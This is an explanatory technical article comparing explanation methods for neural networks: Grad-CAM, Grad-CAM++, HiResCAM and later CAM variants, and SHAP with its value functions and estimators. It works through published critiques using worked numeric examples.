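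Selvaraju and colleagues tested several of these choices by drawing a box around the highlighted region and comparing it with the object's true location. With a single guess per image, the error was 59.65 percent for the standard method and 74.98 percent without the ReLU in step 4. They attribute the higher error to negative cells, which tend to belong to other classes in the photograph. Taking the largest gradient in each feature map instead of the average barely changed the error (59.96 percent). The maps became less accurate in shallower layers, where the detectors respond to small local patterns.

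Using the absolute values of the gradients lowered the error to 58.19 percent, but the maps looked slightly worse. Selvaraju and colleagues also point out that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class. A test on such photographs hardly penalises a method that would also mark the wrong animal if a second one were present.

*Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization* also compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.254, higher than the 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. The paper presents this as evidence of faithfulness, but the correlation is low. The Grad-CAM and occlusion maps for the paper's cat and dog photograph look similar, which suggests a much stronger correlation.

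In another experiment, the researchers trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, and it classified only 82 percent of new images correctly. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair. In the training images, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the total number of images the same, a newly trained network classified 90 percent correctly. A coarse map was enough here because the researchers needed to know only which part of the person affected the classification.

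To add finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map and call the result Guided Grad-CAM. For the cat, it shows the stripes as well as the location. The stripes come from Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly change from class to class, and Grad-CAM determines only the region.

### Grad-CAM++ and its pixel weights

Chattopadhyay and colleagues noticed that Grad-CAM often marks only some of the objects when a photograph contains several of the same class, and only part of the object when it contains just one. They attribute this to the average in step 3, which gives a small weight to any pattern that occupies few cells.

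The Grad-CAM++ paper gives an example with three feature maps of 80 cells each. The layer detects a pattern in 15 cells of the first map, 4 cells of the second and 2 cells of the third. The activation and the gradient are both 1 in those cells and both 0 everywhere else. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. If the patterns don't overlap, the largest patch is 7.5 times as bright as the smallest, although each cell in both patches has the same effect on the class score.

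Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}^{kc} \, \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\Big)$$

Here $Y^c$ is the output to explain, and $\alpha_{ij}^{kc}$ is a separate weight for each cell of the feature map, though it is usually called a pixel weight. In the example, the ideal alphas are 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2 in the cells with a pattern. The feature maps' weights are then $15 \times 1/15 = 1$, $4 \times 1/4 = 1$ and $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, so all three patches are equally bright.

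Real feature maps are not so tidy, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive a general formula. They assume that the output has the same form as in CAM, a weighted sum of the totals of the feature maps. They insert the expression for $w_k^c$, leave out the ReLU, differentiate twice with respect to one activation and solve for alpha:

$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y^c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2} + \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k \,\dfrac{\partial^3 Y^c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^3}}$$

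In a ReLU network the class score is piecewise linear, so its second and third derivatives are zero and the formula gives 0/0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore set $Y^c = \exp(S_c)$. Each derivative of the exponential adds another factor of the ordinary gradient, and after cancelling common factors the formula becomes

$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{1}{2 + \dfrac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \sum_{a,b} A_{ab}^k}.$$

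This needs only the gradients from a single backward pass, so Grad-CAM++ takes about as much computation as Grad-CAM. In the example, the alphas are 1/17, 1/6 and 1/4, and the weights of the feature maps are 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4. The largest weight is now only 1.8 times the smallest.

### The original tests

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16, the network Selvaraju and colleagues had used. They multiplied each photograph by its heatmap, which darkens everything outside the highlighted region, and ran the network on the result. If its confidence in the class fell from 0.8 to 0.4, they counted a drop of 50 percent. On the ImageNet validation set, the average drop was 36.84 percent with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56 percent with Grad-CAM. The drop was smaller with Grad-CAM++ for 70.72 percent of the images.

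A larger highlighted region leaves more of the photograph visible, which may reduce the drop in the network's confidence regardless of which parts of the image the network used. Chattopadhyay and colleagues checked for this by keeping the same fraction of pixels with both methods, and found Grad-CAM++ at least as good at every fraction. The test still runs the network on darkened images unlike those it was trained on, and Sundararajan and colleagues object to tests that alter pixels for this reason.

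The advantage also depended on the network and the data. With ResNet-50, a newer network, the average drops on ImageNet were 28.90 and 30.36 percent. With VGG-16 on another collection of photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007, Grad-CAM++ had the smaller average drop. But Grad-CAM's maps raised the network's confidence on 21.43 percent of images, compared with 18.96 percent for Grad-CAM++.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also showed 13 people who knew nothing about the field a Grad-CAM map and a Grad-CAM++ map for each of 250 images, and asked which better described the object. The images came from the five classes that the network recognised best. The votes for each image added up to one point. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08 and "same" 84.23. These votes show that Grad-CAM++ covers objects better, but not necessarily that it better shows what the network used, although the paper presents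 the study as a test of trust in the network.

### Are the pixel weights doing anything?

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ Is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, argue that nearly all of the improvement comes from discarding negative gradients, and that the alphas contribute almost nothing. They first find several faults in the derivation:

- The starting equation has one unknown for every cell of every feature map, but there is only one equation per class. It has infinitely many solutions, so no amount of rearranging can single one out.
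- The derivation treats the alphas as constants, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides, which gives $\alpha = 2x$ when the answer is $\alpha = x$.
- Even with constant alphas, the derivative is wrong. It leaves out terms from the other feature maps and from pairs of cells.
- Adding a linear function of the activations to $Y^c$ changes the equation but not the alphas, which can't be solutions to both versions.
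- The exponential is an arbitrary choice. With $\exp(\lambda S_c)$ for any positive $\lambda$, the second term in the denominator is $\lambda$ times as large, and nothing in the derivation requires $\lambda = 1$.

A formula with a faulty derivation might still work well, so Lerma and Lucas also measured the alphas. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, for one sample image, the second term in the denominator was mostly between −0.2 and 0.15, which is small compared with the first term, 2. They report alphas of about 0.48 to 0.53, although those limits would give 0.47 to 0.56, which is still close to one half. Across 10,000 images, they found that the alphas were similarly concentrated around one half. If every alpha is close to one half, Grad-CAM++ just adds up the positive gradients and halves the total, and the factor of one half disappears when the software scales the colours.

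This isn't visible in the example with three feature maps because its gradients are so large. The table shows how the weights change if the gradients are 0.01 instead of 1.

| Cells with the pattern | Grad-CAM, gradients of 1 | Ideal alphas, gradients of 1 | Practical formula, gradients of 1 | Practical formula, gradients of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.188 | 1 | 0.882 | 0.0698 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.0196 |
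| 2 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.0099 |
| Largest divided by smallest | 7.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 7.0 |

The equalising effect comes entirely from the second term in the denominator, which is the gradient times the total activation of the feature map. For 15 cells with gradients of 1, this term is 15 and outweighs the first term, 2. If the gradients are 0.01, it is only 0.15, so the alphas hardly vary and the weights again depend on the number of cells.

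Real networks are likely to produce small values. If the gradient is similar across a feature map, the second term is roughly that map's contribution to the class score. In VGG-16, 512 feature maps share the score, so a score of 20 gives an average contribution of about 0.04. Setting $\lambda$ to 100 would restore the effect in the last column, so the strength of the equalisation depends on a constant that Chattopadhyay and colleagues had no reason to fix at 1.

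Lerma and Lucas also found that the formula is numerically unstable. When the second term is close to −2, the denominator is close to zero and the alpha becomes very large in magnitude. The alphas ranged from −83.78 to 42.94 for the sample image, and from −1,398,101.4 to 559,240.56 across the whole collection. These outliers probably have little effect on ordinary Grad-CAM++ maps, though. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so the second term can be negative only where the gradient is negative, and Grad-CAM++ multiplies the alpha by zero there.

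The outliers do matter if the method keeps negative gradients. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried this on PASCAL VOC 2007, and the average drop rose from 19.53 to 32.43 percent, worse than Grad-CAM's 28.54. Lerma and Lucas cite the result as evidence that the method works because it uses only positive gradients. But keeping negative gradients also lets the unstable alphas affect the result, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the gradients.

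Lerma and Lucas's own experiment is a better test. It adds a third method, Grad-CAM+, which is Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero before averaging. They had found this version labelled "Grad-CAM" in some software, so a map with that label may already be close to Grad-CAM++. They used 4,219 images for which the network gave the right class a probability above 0.5, and darkened each one according to each method's heatmap. To compare two methods, they divided the network's output on the first method's darkened image by its output on the second's, then took the geometric mean over all images. A mean above 1 favours the first method.

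| Comparison | Maps from gradients of the class score | Maps from gradients of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM+ against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM+ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Most of the advantage over Grad-CAM therefore remains without the alphas. "Equivalent" is a fair description for maps based on probabilities, where the ratio for a single image typically differed from the average by a factor of about 1.1. For maps based on class scores, the factor was about 1.5, so the two methods can still differ noticeably on individual images. Lerma and Lucas call for comparisons on other datasets and networks.

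Using only positive gradients leaves no negative weights. Since the activations aren't negative either, no term in the sum can lower a cell's value, and the ReLU in step 4 has no effect. A feature map that provides evidence against "dog" can no longer cancel part of the highlighted region. This may help the map cover a whole dog, but it removes the subtraction that Selvaraju and colleagues found useful for excluding other classes from the map.

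### Can the maps mark places that the network ignores?

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both give each feature map a single weight for the whole image. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that this can highlight locations the network did not use. For example, suppose a feature map has two cells with activations 4 and 5, and the class score is 2 times the first activation plus 0 times the second. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM assigns the cells values of 4 and 5, making the second cell brighter even though it has no influence on the score.

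Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\, A_{ij}^k$$

This gives 8 and 0, which is how the score of 8 arises. If a network has only one fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, these products are exactly the terms that the network adds up to get the score, apart from a constant. Draelos and Carin can therefore prove that HiResCAM marks the cells that raised the score. (The calculation is Gradient × Input applied to feature maps instead of pixels, a connection that a later section takes up.)

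The proof doesn't cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as the original VGG. In those networks, a zero gradient may reflect saturation, so the cell may still have mattered. The objection doesn't apply to networks with global average pooling, such as standard ResNets, because every cell in a feature map has the same gradient, which makes CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM coincide. Draelos and Carin therefore had to remove the pooling from their test networks to make the methods differ.

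In experiments on PASCAL VOC 2012, the HiResCAM paper measured the distance between each heatmap and the locations that the network used. This distance was always zero for HiResCAM because its map is provably identical to those locations, so the distances for Grad-CAM only measure how far its maps differ from HiResCAM's. The paper's crowdsourced comparison of 250 pairs of maps is more informative. Workers usually judged Grad-CAM's highlighted region to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, 71 percent of the answers called Grad-CAM's region larger and 14 percent HiResCAM's, but for potted plants the figures were 22 and 68 percent.

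Grad-CAM also outlined objects slightly better. With the modified ResNet, its regions overlapped the true outlines by 31.8 percent on average, compared with 29.1 percent for HiResCAM. Overlap here is the shared area divided by the total area the two cover. Draelos and Carin conclude that Grad-CAM is useful for finding objects but unreliable for explaining the network. The same distinction applies to the 13 people's preference for Grad-CAM++, because a map can show the object better while reflecting the network's calculation less accurately.

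*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) tested the objection on a network that cannot use part of its input. The researchers modified VGG-16 so that the layer after the convolutions ignores the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in every feature map, and trained it on ImageNet. The right class was still among its top five predictions for 87.0 percent of images. They then gave it images with two objects of the same class, one in the part of the image that the network uses and one in the part that it cannot use. Grad-CAM and related methods highlighted much of the part that it cannot use.

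They also studied a small network with random weights and a single linear layer that ignores the lower half of the feature maps. They proved that with more than 20 feature maps, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the half that the network ignores. Because the proof covers only an untrained network, the experiment with the trained VGG is important.

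The same experiment shows a problem with enlarging the map. The network ignores 9 of 14 rows of cells, or 64 percent of the grid, but the part of the photograph with no influence is a strip 54 pixels high, only 24 percent of the image. Each cell in a late layer responds to a much larger area than the block it covers in the enlarged heatmap, so the rows above the wall still receive information from pixels well below it. Even HiResCAM's guarantee applies only to cells, so a highlighted cell doesn't prove that the pixels directly under it mattered.

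### Later variants

Several later methods keep one weight per feature map but calculate it differently. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It enlarges each feature map, uses it as a mask on the photograph and bases the map's weight on the network's score for the masked photograph, which requires 512 forward passes for a layer with 512 feature maps. Ablation-CAM sets each feature map to zero in turn and bases the weight on how far the class score falls. XGrad-CAM still averages gradients, but cells with stronger activations count for more. These weights may better measure how much a feature map matters as a whole, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that all three methods still apply each weight to an entire map, as Grad-CAM++ does.

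LayerCAM instead multiplies each activation by the positive part of its own gradient, so it is HiResCAM without the negative gradients. Its designers also apply it to earlier layers, where the feature maps are finer. In the example with 80 cells, LayerCAM and HiResCAM both give every cell with a pattern a value of $1 \times 1 = 1$. This makes all three patches equally bright, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted, and they stay equal if the gradients shrink to 0.01.

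## How does SHAP assign importance, and when does it use gradients?

SHAP starts from an input with every feature missing and measures how the model's output changes as it adds the features one by one. The basic calculation uses only the model's outputs, but it needs so many of them that some versions of SHAP for neural networks use gradients to reduce the computation.

### The Shapley value

Suppose a photograph of a dog consists of three regions: the head, the body and a leash. Depending on which regions are visible, a network might give "dog" these class scores:

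| Visible | None | Head | Body | Leash | Head, body | Head, leash | Body, leash | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

The head adds 6 points if it appears first but only 4 if the body is already visible, so the credit it deserves depends on the order. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. Three regions have six:

| Order of appearance | Head adds | Body adds | Leash adds |
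|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, leash | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Head, leash, body | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Body, head, leash | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Body, leash, head | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Leash, head, body | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Leash, body, head | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **5** | **2.5** | **0.5** |

The three values add up to 8, the full score. Hiding one region at a time, as an occlusion map does, would give 4, 2 and 1, which add up to only 7.

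For $n$ features, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features, $S$ is a set that doesn't include feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

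Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, called efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity. Efficiency is another name for completeness. The other three correspond to the symmetry, dummy and linearity axioms for Integrated Gradients, but they apply to $v$ instead of the network's function.

Additivity is the hardest of these to justify. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) note that game theorists have called it "mathematically convenient". They give the example of a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. All the features then get the same Shapley value, even if one feature is 10 and another is 0.1.

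Lundberg and Lee claim that only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is the same property as completeness, and missingness gives zero to absent features. Consistency requires that a feature's value not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample. A method that always adds the features in one fixed order has all three properties, but for a product of three equal features it gives nearly all the credit to the last. The proof therefore also needs symmetry.

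### What counts as a missing feature?

SHAP's results depend on what takes the place of each missing feature, because this choice determines the value function $v$. There are three common options:

- **Baseline.** Missing features take their values from one reference input $x'$, so $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$, where $\bar S$ is the set of missing features.
- **Marginal.** Missing features take their values from randomly chosen examples in the data, regardless of the features that are present, and $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ is the average output.
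- **Conditional.** The average covers only examples that match the input on the features that are present, so $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional version. This version is hard to compute, so they assume the features are independent, which turns it into the marginal version. If the model is also linear, the average example can serve as a single baseline. Kumar and colleagues point out that Kernel SHAP is defined as a conditional method but computes marginal values in practice because of the independence assumption.

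The difference matters when features are correlated. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives the example of a moving company whose applicants are 50 percent men who lift well, 40 percent men who don't and 10 percent women who don't. One hiring model accepts every man and ignores lifting. Another accepts only men who lift well. Both output 1 for a man who lifts well. The table shows how two of Merrick and Taly's value functions, and an added one with a zero baseline (a woman who doesn't lift well), explain this output.

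| Value function | Accepts all men: sex | Accepts all men: lifting | Accepts men who lift well: sex | Accepts men who lift well: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Marginal | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |

The conditional version gives lifting credit even though the first model ignores it. That model accepts 90 percent of applicants. All the good lifters in the data are men, so learning that an applicant lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1. Lifting therefore adds 0.1 if it is considered before sex and nothing if it is considered after. In the marginal version, learning about lifting leaves the expected output at 0.9, because the applicant's sex is still drawn from the whole data set.

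The zero baseline gives sensible answers here only because the column "is male" uses zero for women. If the column were "is female", the baseline would be a man, and sex would get no credit from either model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect in a linear model, where recoding gender changes its attribution from 0 to −10 without changing the prediction.

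Many papers call marginal values "interventional" because the method sets the model's inputs without regard to how they depend on each other in the world. But *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses the word for replacements that follow a causal model of the data. This is closer to *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which credits a feature with its total effect, including its effects through other features.

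### Estimating the values

With $n$ features there are $2^n$ possible sets, so 20 features require over a million values of $v$. Most SHAP software therefore estimates the Shapley values.

Kernel SHAP does this with a regression. It modifies LIME, an earlier method that hides random parts of the input, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them. The linear model has one coefficient per feature, and the coefficients are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the regression includes every set and gives a set with $k$ of the $n$ features the weight

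$$\pi(k) = \frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n - k)}.$$

For 15 features, Kernel SHAP gives a set with one feature present 1,716 times as much weight as a set with seven. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the attributions to add up to the right total. In practice, Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of the sets, so its estimates vary between runs. Merrick and Taly criticise earlier methods for not reporting this uncertainty and show how to compute confidence intervals.

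Deep SHAP uses DeepLIFT's backward pass to chain together Shapley values calculated for small components of the network, such as a max-pooling unit. Lundberg and Lee tested the rule for maximums by asking 52 people to divide a $5 profit among three men who had scored 5, 4 and 0, where the profit was set by the highest score. The Shapley division is $3, $2 and $0, and people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the original DeepLIFT or LIME. This suggests that people find the rule fair, but it doesn't show that chaining it through a whole network gives the right answer.

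Deep SHAP does not generally compute exact Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a network that multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then multiplies the result by $x_3$. If every input is 1 and the baseline is 0, Deep SHAP gives ¼, ¼ and ½, although the Shapley values are ⅓ each. Deep SHAP can also be inexact for linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline, although Sarpong and Commey call it exact in that case. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ at $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$ with a zero baseline, Deep SHAP gives 6 and −1, while the Shapley values are 5.5 and −0.5.

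The original Deep SHAP used the average input as its only baseline. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that, for marginal Shapley values, it is correct to compute attributions with each of many background examples as the baseline and then average the results. The two methods give the same attributions for linear models, but not in general.

GradientSHAP, also known as expected gradients, uses ordinary gradients. It averages Integrated Gradients over baselines from the data:

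$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

For each sample, the program picks a random background example $x'$ and a random number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which sets a point on the line from $x'$ to the input. Averaging over many samples replaces calculating a full integral for each background example.

| Estimator | Gradients | Main source of error |
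|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | None | Too few sampled sets |
| Deep SHAP | A modified backward pass | Chaining the multipliers |
| GradientSHAP | Ordinary gradients | Too few samples, and a different target from Kernel SHAP |

All three usually replace missing features without regard to the features present. GradientSHAP's "different target" is a continuous version of the Shapley value, explained below.

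In the widely used shap package, users have to select DeepExplainer to run Deep SHAP or GradientExplainer to run GradientSHAP. The general-purpose Explainer class doesn't select either for a neural network. In recent versions, it usually runs the network on inputs with features missing. It adds features in random orders for a table with many columns, and splits an image into smaller and smaller rectangles. A heatmap labeled "SHAP" may therefore involve no gradients, so its description should name the explainer.

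### SHAP on photographs

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, too many for Kernel SHAP to treat as separate features. The usual solution is to group them into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Each superpixel then counts as one feature, which the program hides or shows as a whole.

Lundberg and Lee describe a mapping for LIME that fills a hidden patch with an average of neighbouring pixels. A program can also fill the patch with black, grey, a blurred copy of the photograph, or the same patch from other photographs. Using other photographs estimates marginal values, but the network must run once for each pairing of mask and photograph, so 1,000 masks and 50 background photographs require 50,000 runs. Conditional values are harder to estimate because another photograph is unlikely to match more than a few fixed pixels, so the program needs a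 model that can generate plausible replacements.

Every pixel in a superpixel gets the same attribution, so the heatmap looks like a coloured mosaic. The patch boundaries come from the colours in the photograph and don't depend on the network. Deep SHAP and GradientSHAP score each pixel separately, and their heatmaps are as fine as those of Integrated Gradients and often as speckled.

On small images, Kernel SHAP can assign importance to individual pixels. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain a network that reads handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. To compare attribution methods, they used each one to choose which 20 percent of pixels to hide to turn an 8 into a 3. Across 20 images, the pixels chosen using methods closer to the Shapley values shifted the network's output further towards 3. The test was small, and it may favor Kernel SHAP, which also computes its attributions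 by hiding pixels.

### Integrated Gradients as a Shapley value

The Shapley value switches each feature from absent to present in a single step, while Integrated Gradients moves all the features together gradually. Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two by dividing each feature's change into $m$ equal steps and treating each step as a separate player. The steps are added in random order, and a feature's attribution is the sum of its steps' Shapley values. As $m$ grows, the paths produced by these random orders stay closer to the straight line from baseline to input, and for a smooth function the result approaches Integrated Gradients.

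For example, take $f = (x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a zero baseline. The output is 216.

| Steps per feature | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Shapley value) | 170 | 46 |
| 2 | 175 | 41 |
| 10 | 179 | 37 |
| Unlimited (Integrated Gradients) | 180 | 36 |

The limit is called the Aumann-Shapley value, from a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley about games with players too small to matter individually. Integrated Gradients computes this value for a single baseline, with error only from approximating the integral. GradientSHAP estimates the average of this value over many baselines, so taking more samples won't necessarily bring its results closer to Kernel SHAP's.

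Each version is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms. Both lists include linearity, dummy, symmetry and indifference to units of measurement. Integrated Gradients also satisfies proportionality, which in the example requires the attributions to have the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs. The ordinary Shapley value instead satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that if the output never falls when a feature increases, increasing that feature must not reduce its attribution.

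With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients runs the network on darker copies of the photograph, while the ordinary Shapley method runs it on copies with some pixels blacked out. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the partly blacked-out copies less realistic.

### Many Shapley values for one prediction

All of these value functions give attributions that satisfy Shapley's axioms, because the axioms apply to $v$ and not directly to the model. A feature that the model ignores can still change a conditional $v$, as lifting did. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the uniqueness result is meaningless for explaining models because so many versions are possible.

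In a test on a linear model of diabetes that used only three of its ten features, conditional values gave all seven unused features nonzero attributions. The values were also unstable when estimated directly from the data. If a patient's measurements are so precise that nobody else shares them, any one of them identifies the patient. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, so averaging over orders gives every feature the same attribution. A tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this.

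Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that marginal values are the right choice. They consider SHAP partly correct in practice because it uses marginal values as an approximation, and they argue that attempts to "improve" that approximation make it worse.

Kumar and colleagues see problems with both. Marginal values require running the model on impossible inputs. If one column of a table is the product of two others, replacing it at random breaks that relationship and produces rows unlike any the model was trained on. The researchers cite an attack that exploits this weakness, in which a model discriminates on real applicants but gives fair outputs on the unnatural inputs that Kernel SHAP creates.

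Conditional Shapley values avoid impossible inputs, but they depend on which columns count as features. Suppose the expected output is 0 with nothing known, 4 with feature A known, 6 with feature B known and 8 with both known. The Shapley values are 3 for A and 5 for B. Adding an exact copy of B as a third feature changes all three values to 2.67, even though the model's predictions stay the same. Kumar and colleagues warn that a fairness audit could therefore reach a different result depending on whether it includes a column that duplicates a sensitive one.

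Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in reply, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. Marginal values are "true to the model" and suit a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what the bank's model used. A biologist who cares about the disease rather than any particular model of it would do better with conditional values, which are "true to the data".

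They tested both cases. For loans, they reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with those with the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they ranked the features by marginal values. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is exactly the change that resetting it produces. For biology, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional values found more of the 40, because the model had picked some genes out of correlated groups and ignored others that were equally informative. But this argument depends on the type of model, since marginal values can also find the relevant genes if the model spreads its weights across correlated ones.

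Another defence, from Merrick and Taly, is to choose the comparison to fit the question. Marginal Shapley values are averages of comparisons with single reference inputs, so these inputs can come from a relevant group instead of the whole data set. Sundararajan and Najmi similarly suggest that a baseline for a rejected applicant could keep the applicant's own age, so that the explanation attributes importance only to things the applicant can change.

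Researchers still disagree about which version should be the default. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports an argument that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls that version standard and estimates it with networks pretrained to make predictions from tables. Chen, Covert and colleagues say the two versions are by far the most common in practice.

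Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, look for regions of the data where the choice matters less. Their example is the model $3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, in which $x_2$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and $x_4$ tends to follow $x_3$. Over all the data, $x_1$ alone has no effect on average because its positive and negative effects cancel. Among examples with $x_2 = 1$, $x_1$ contributes $3x_1$ whether or not the method takes the other features into account. Splitting the data by $x_3$ likewise removes the difference between marginal and conditional values for $x_4$. However, each explanation is then narrower, because it compares the input only with others in its own region.

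### Do Shapley values track relevance?

Another criticism applies even to exact Shapley values for models with independent features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. The paper presents models in which irrelevant features have nonzero Shapley values and relevant ones have zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for functions of any number of yes-or-no features, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one.

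A model with two features shows how such a mismatch arises. Suppose the output is 0 if $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, and 1 otherwise, and that all four combinations are equally common. For the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$, the output is 1. Knowing $x_1$ is enough to guarantee this output, while knowing $x_2$ is neither enough by itself nor needed once $x_1$ is known, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. But the Shapley value of $x_2$ is −⅛, because learning that $x_2 = 1$ when $x_1$ is unknown lowers the expected output from ¾ to ½.

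*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed" and suggests leaving some sets of features out of the calculation. The example allows a milder conclusion. The value −⅛ correctly measures how $x_2 = 1$ made an output of 1 less likely before $x_1$ was known, whereas relevance depends on which values are enough to determine the output. Zero values for relevant features are a bigger problem in practice, because readers will probably assume that the model ignored those features. A relevant feature makes a nonzero contribution to at least one set, so its value can be zero only if positive and negative contributions cancel.

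## When does the mathematics force different methods to agree?

Two heatmaps will match if their formulas are equivalent for the given network. Ancona and colleagues worked out when this happens for Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients (IG), DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, and LRP with the epsilon rule (ε-LRP). They compared these with Occlusion-1, which sets one feature at a time to zero and measures how far the class score falls.

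With a zero baseline, each of these methods multiplies a feature's value by some version of the slope of the class score:

- Gradient × Input takes the slope at the input itself.
- IG averages the slope while all the features grow together from zero to their actual values.
- Occlusion-1 in effect averages the slope while one feature grows from zero and the others stay at their actual values.
- ε-LRP and DeepLIFT replace the slope of each nonlinearity inside the network with a ratio.

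Shapley values with a zero baseline also average the slope, over routes that add the features one at a time in every possible order. If the slope is the same everywhere, all these methods must agree.

### The modified chain rule

In the gradient's sum over paths from a pixel to the class score, Ancona and colleagues put a general function $g$ in place of the slopes of the nonlinearities:

$$\frac{\partial^g S_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p \in P_{ic}} \Big( \prod w_p \prod g(z)_p \Big)$$

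Here $P_{ic}$ is the set of paths from input $i$ to the score for class $c$, $w_p$ denotes the weights along path $p$, and $z$ is the value entering each nonlinearity. If $g$ is the slope $h'(z)$ of the nonlinearity $h$, the formula gives the ordinary gradient.

ε-LRP equals the input multiplied by this modified gradient, with $g = h(z)/z$. The proof works down from the class score, whose relevance is the score itself. Suppose that the relevance of every unit in some layer equals its activation times the modified gradient at that unit. The epsilon rule divides this relevance by $z$ and multiplies it by what each unit below sent, which is a weight times an activation. Since the upper unit's activation is $h(z)$, the result is the lower unit's activation times a weight times $h(z)/z$. Adding this up over all the units above gives the same form one layer further down. The proof assumes that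 $\epsilon$ is negligible and that $z$ includes the bias.

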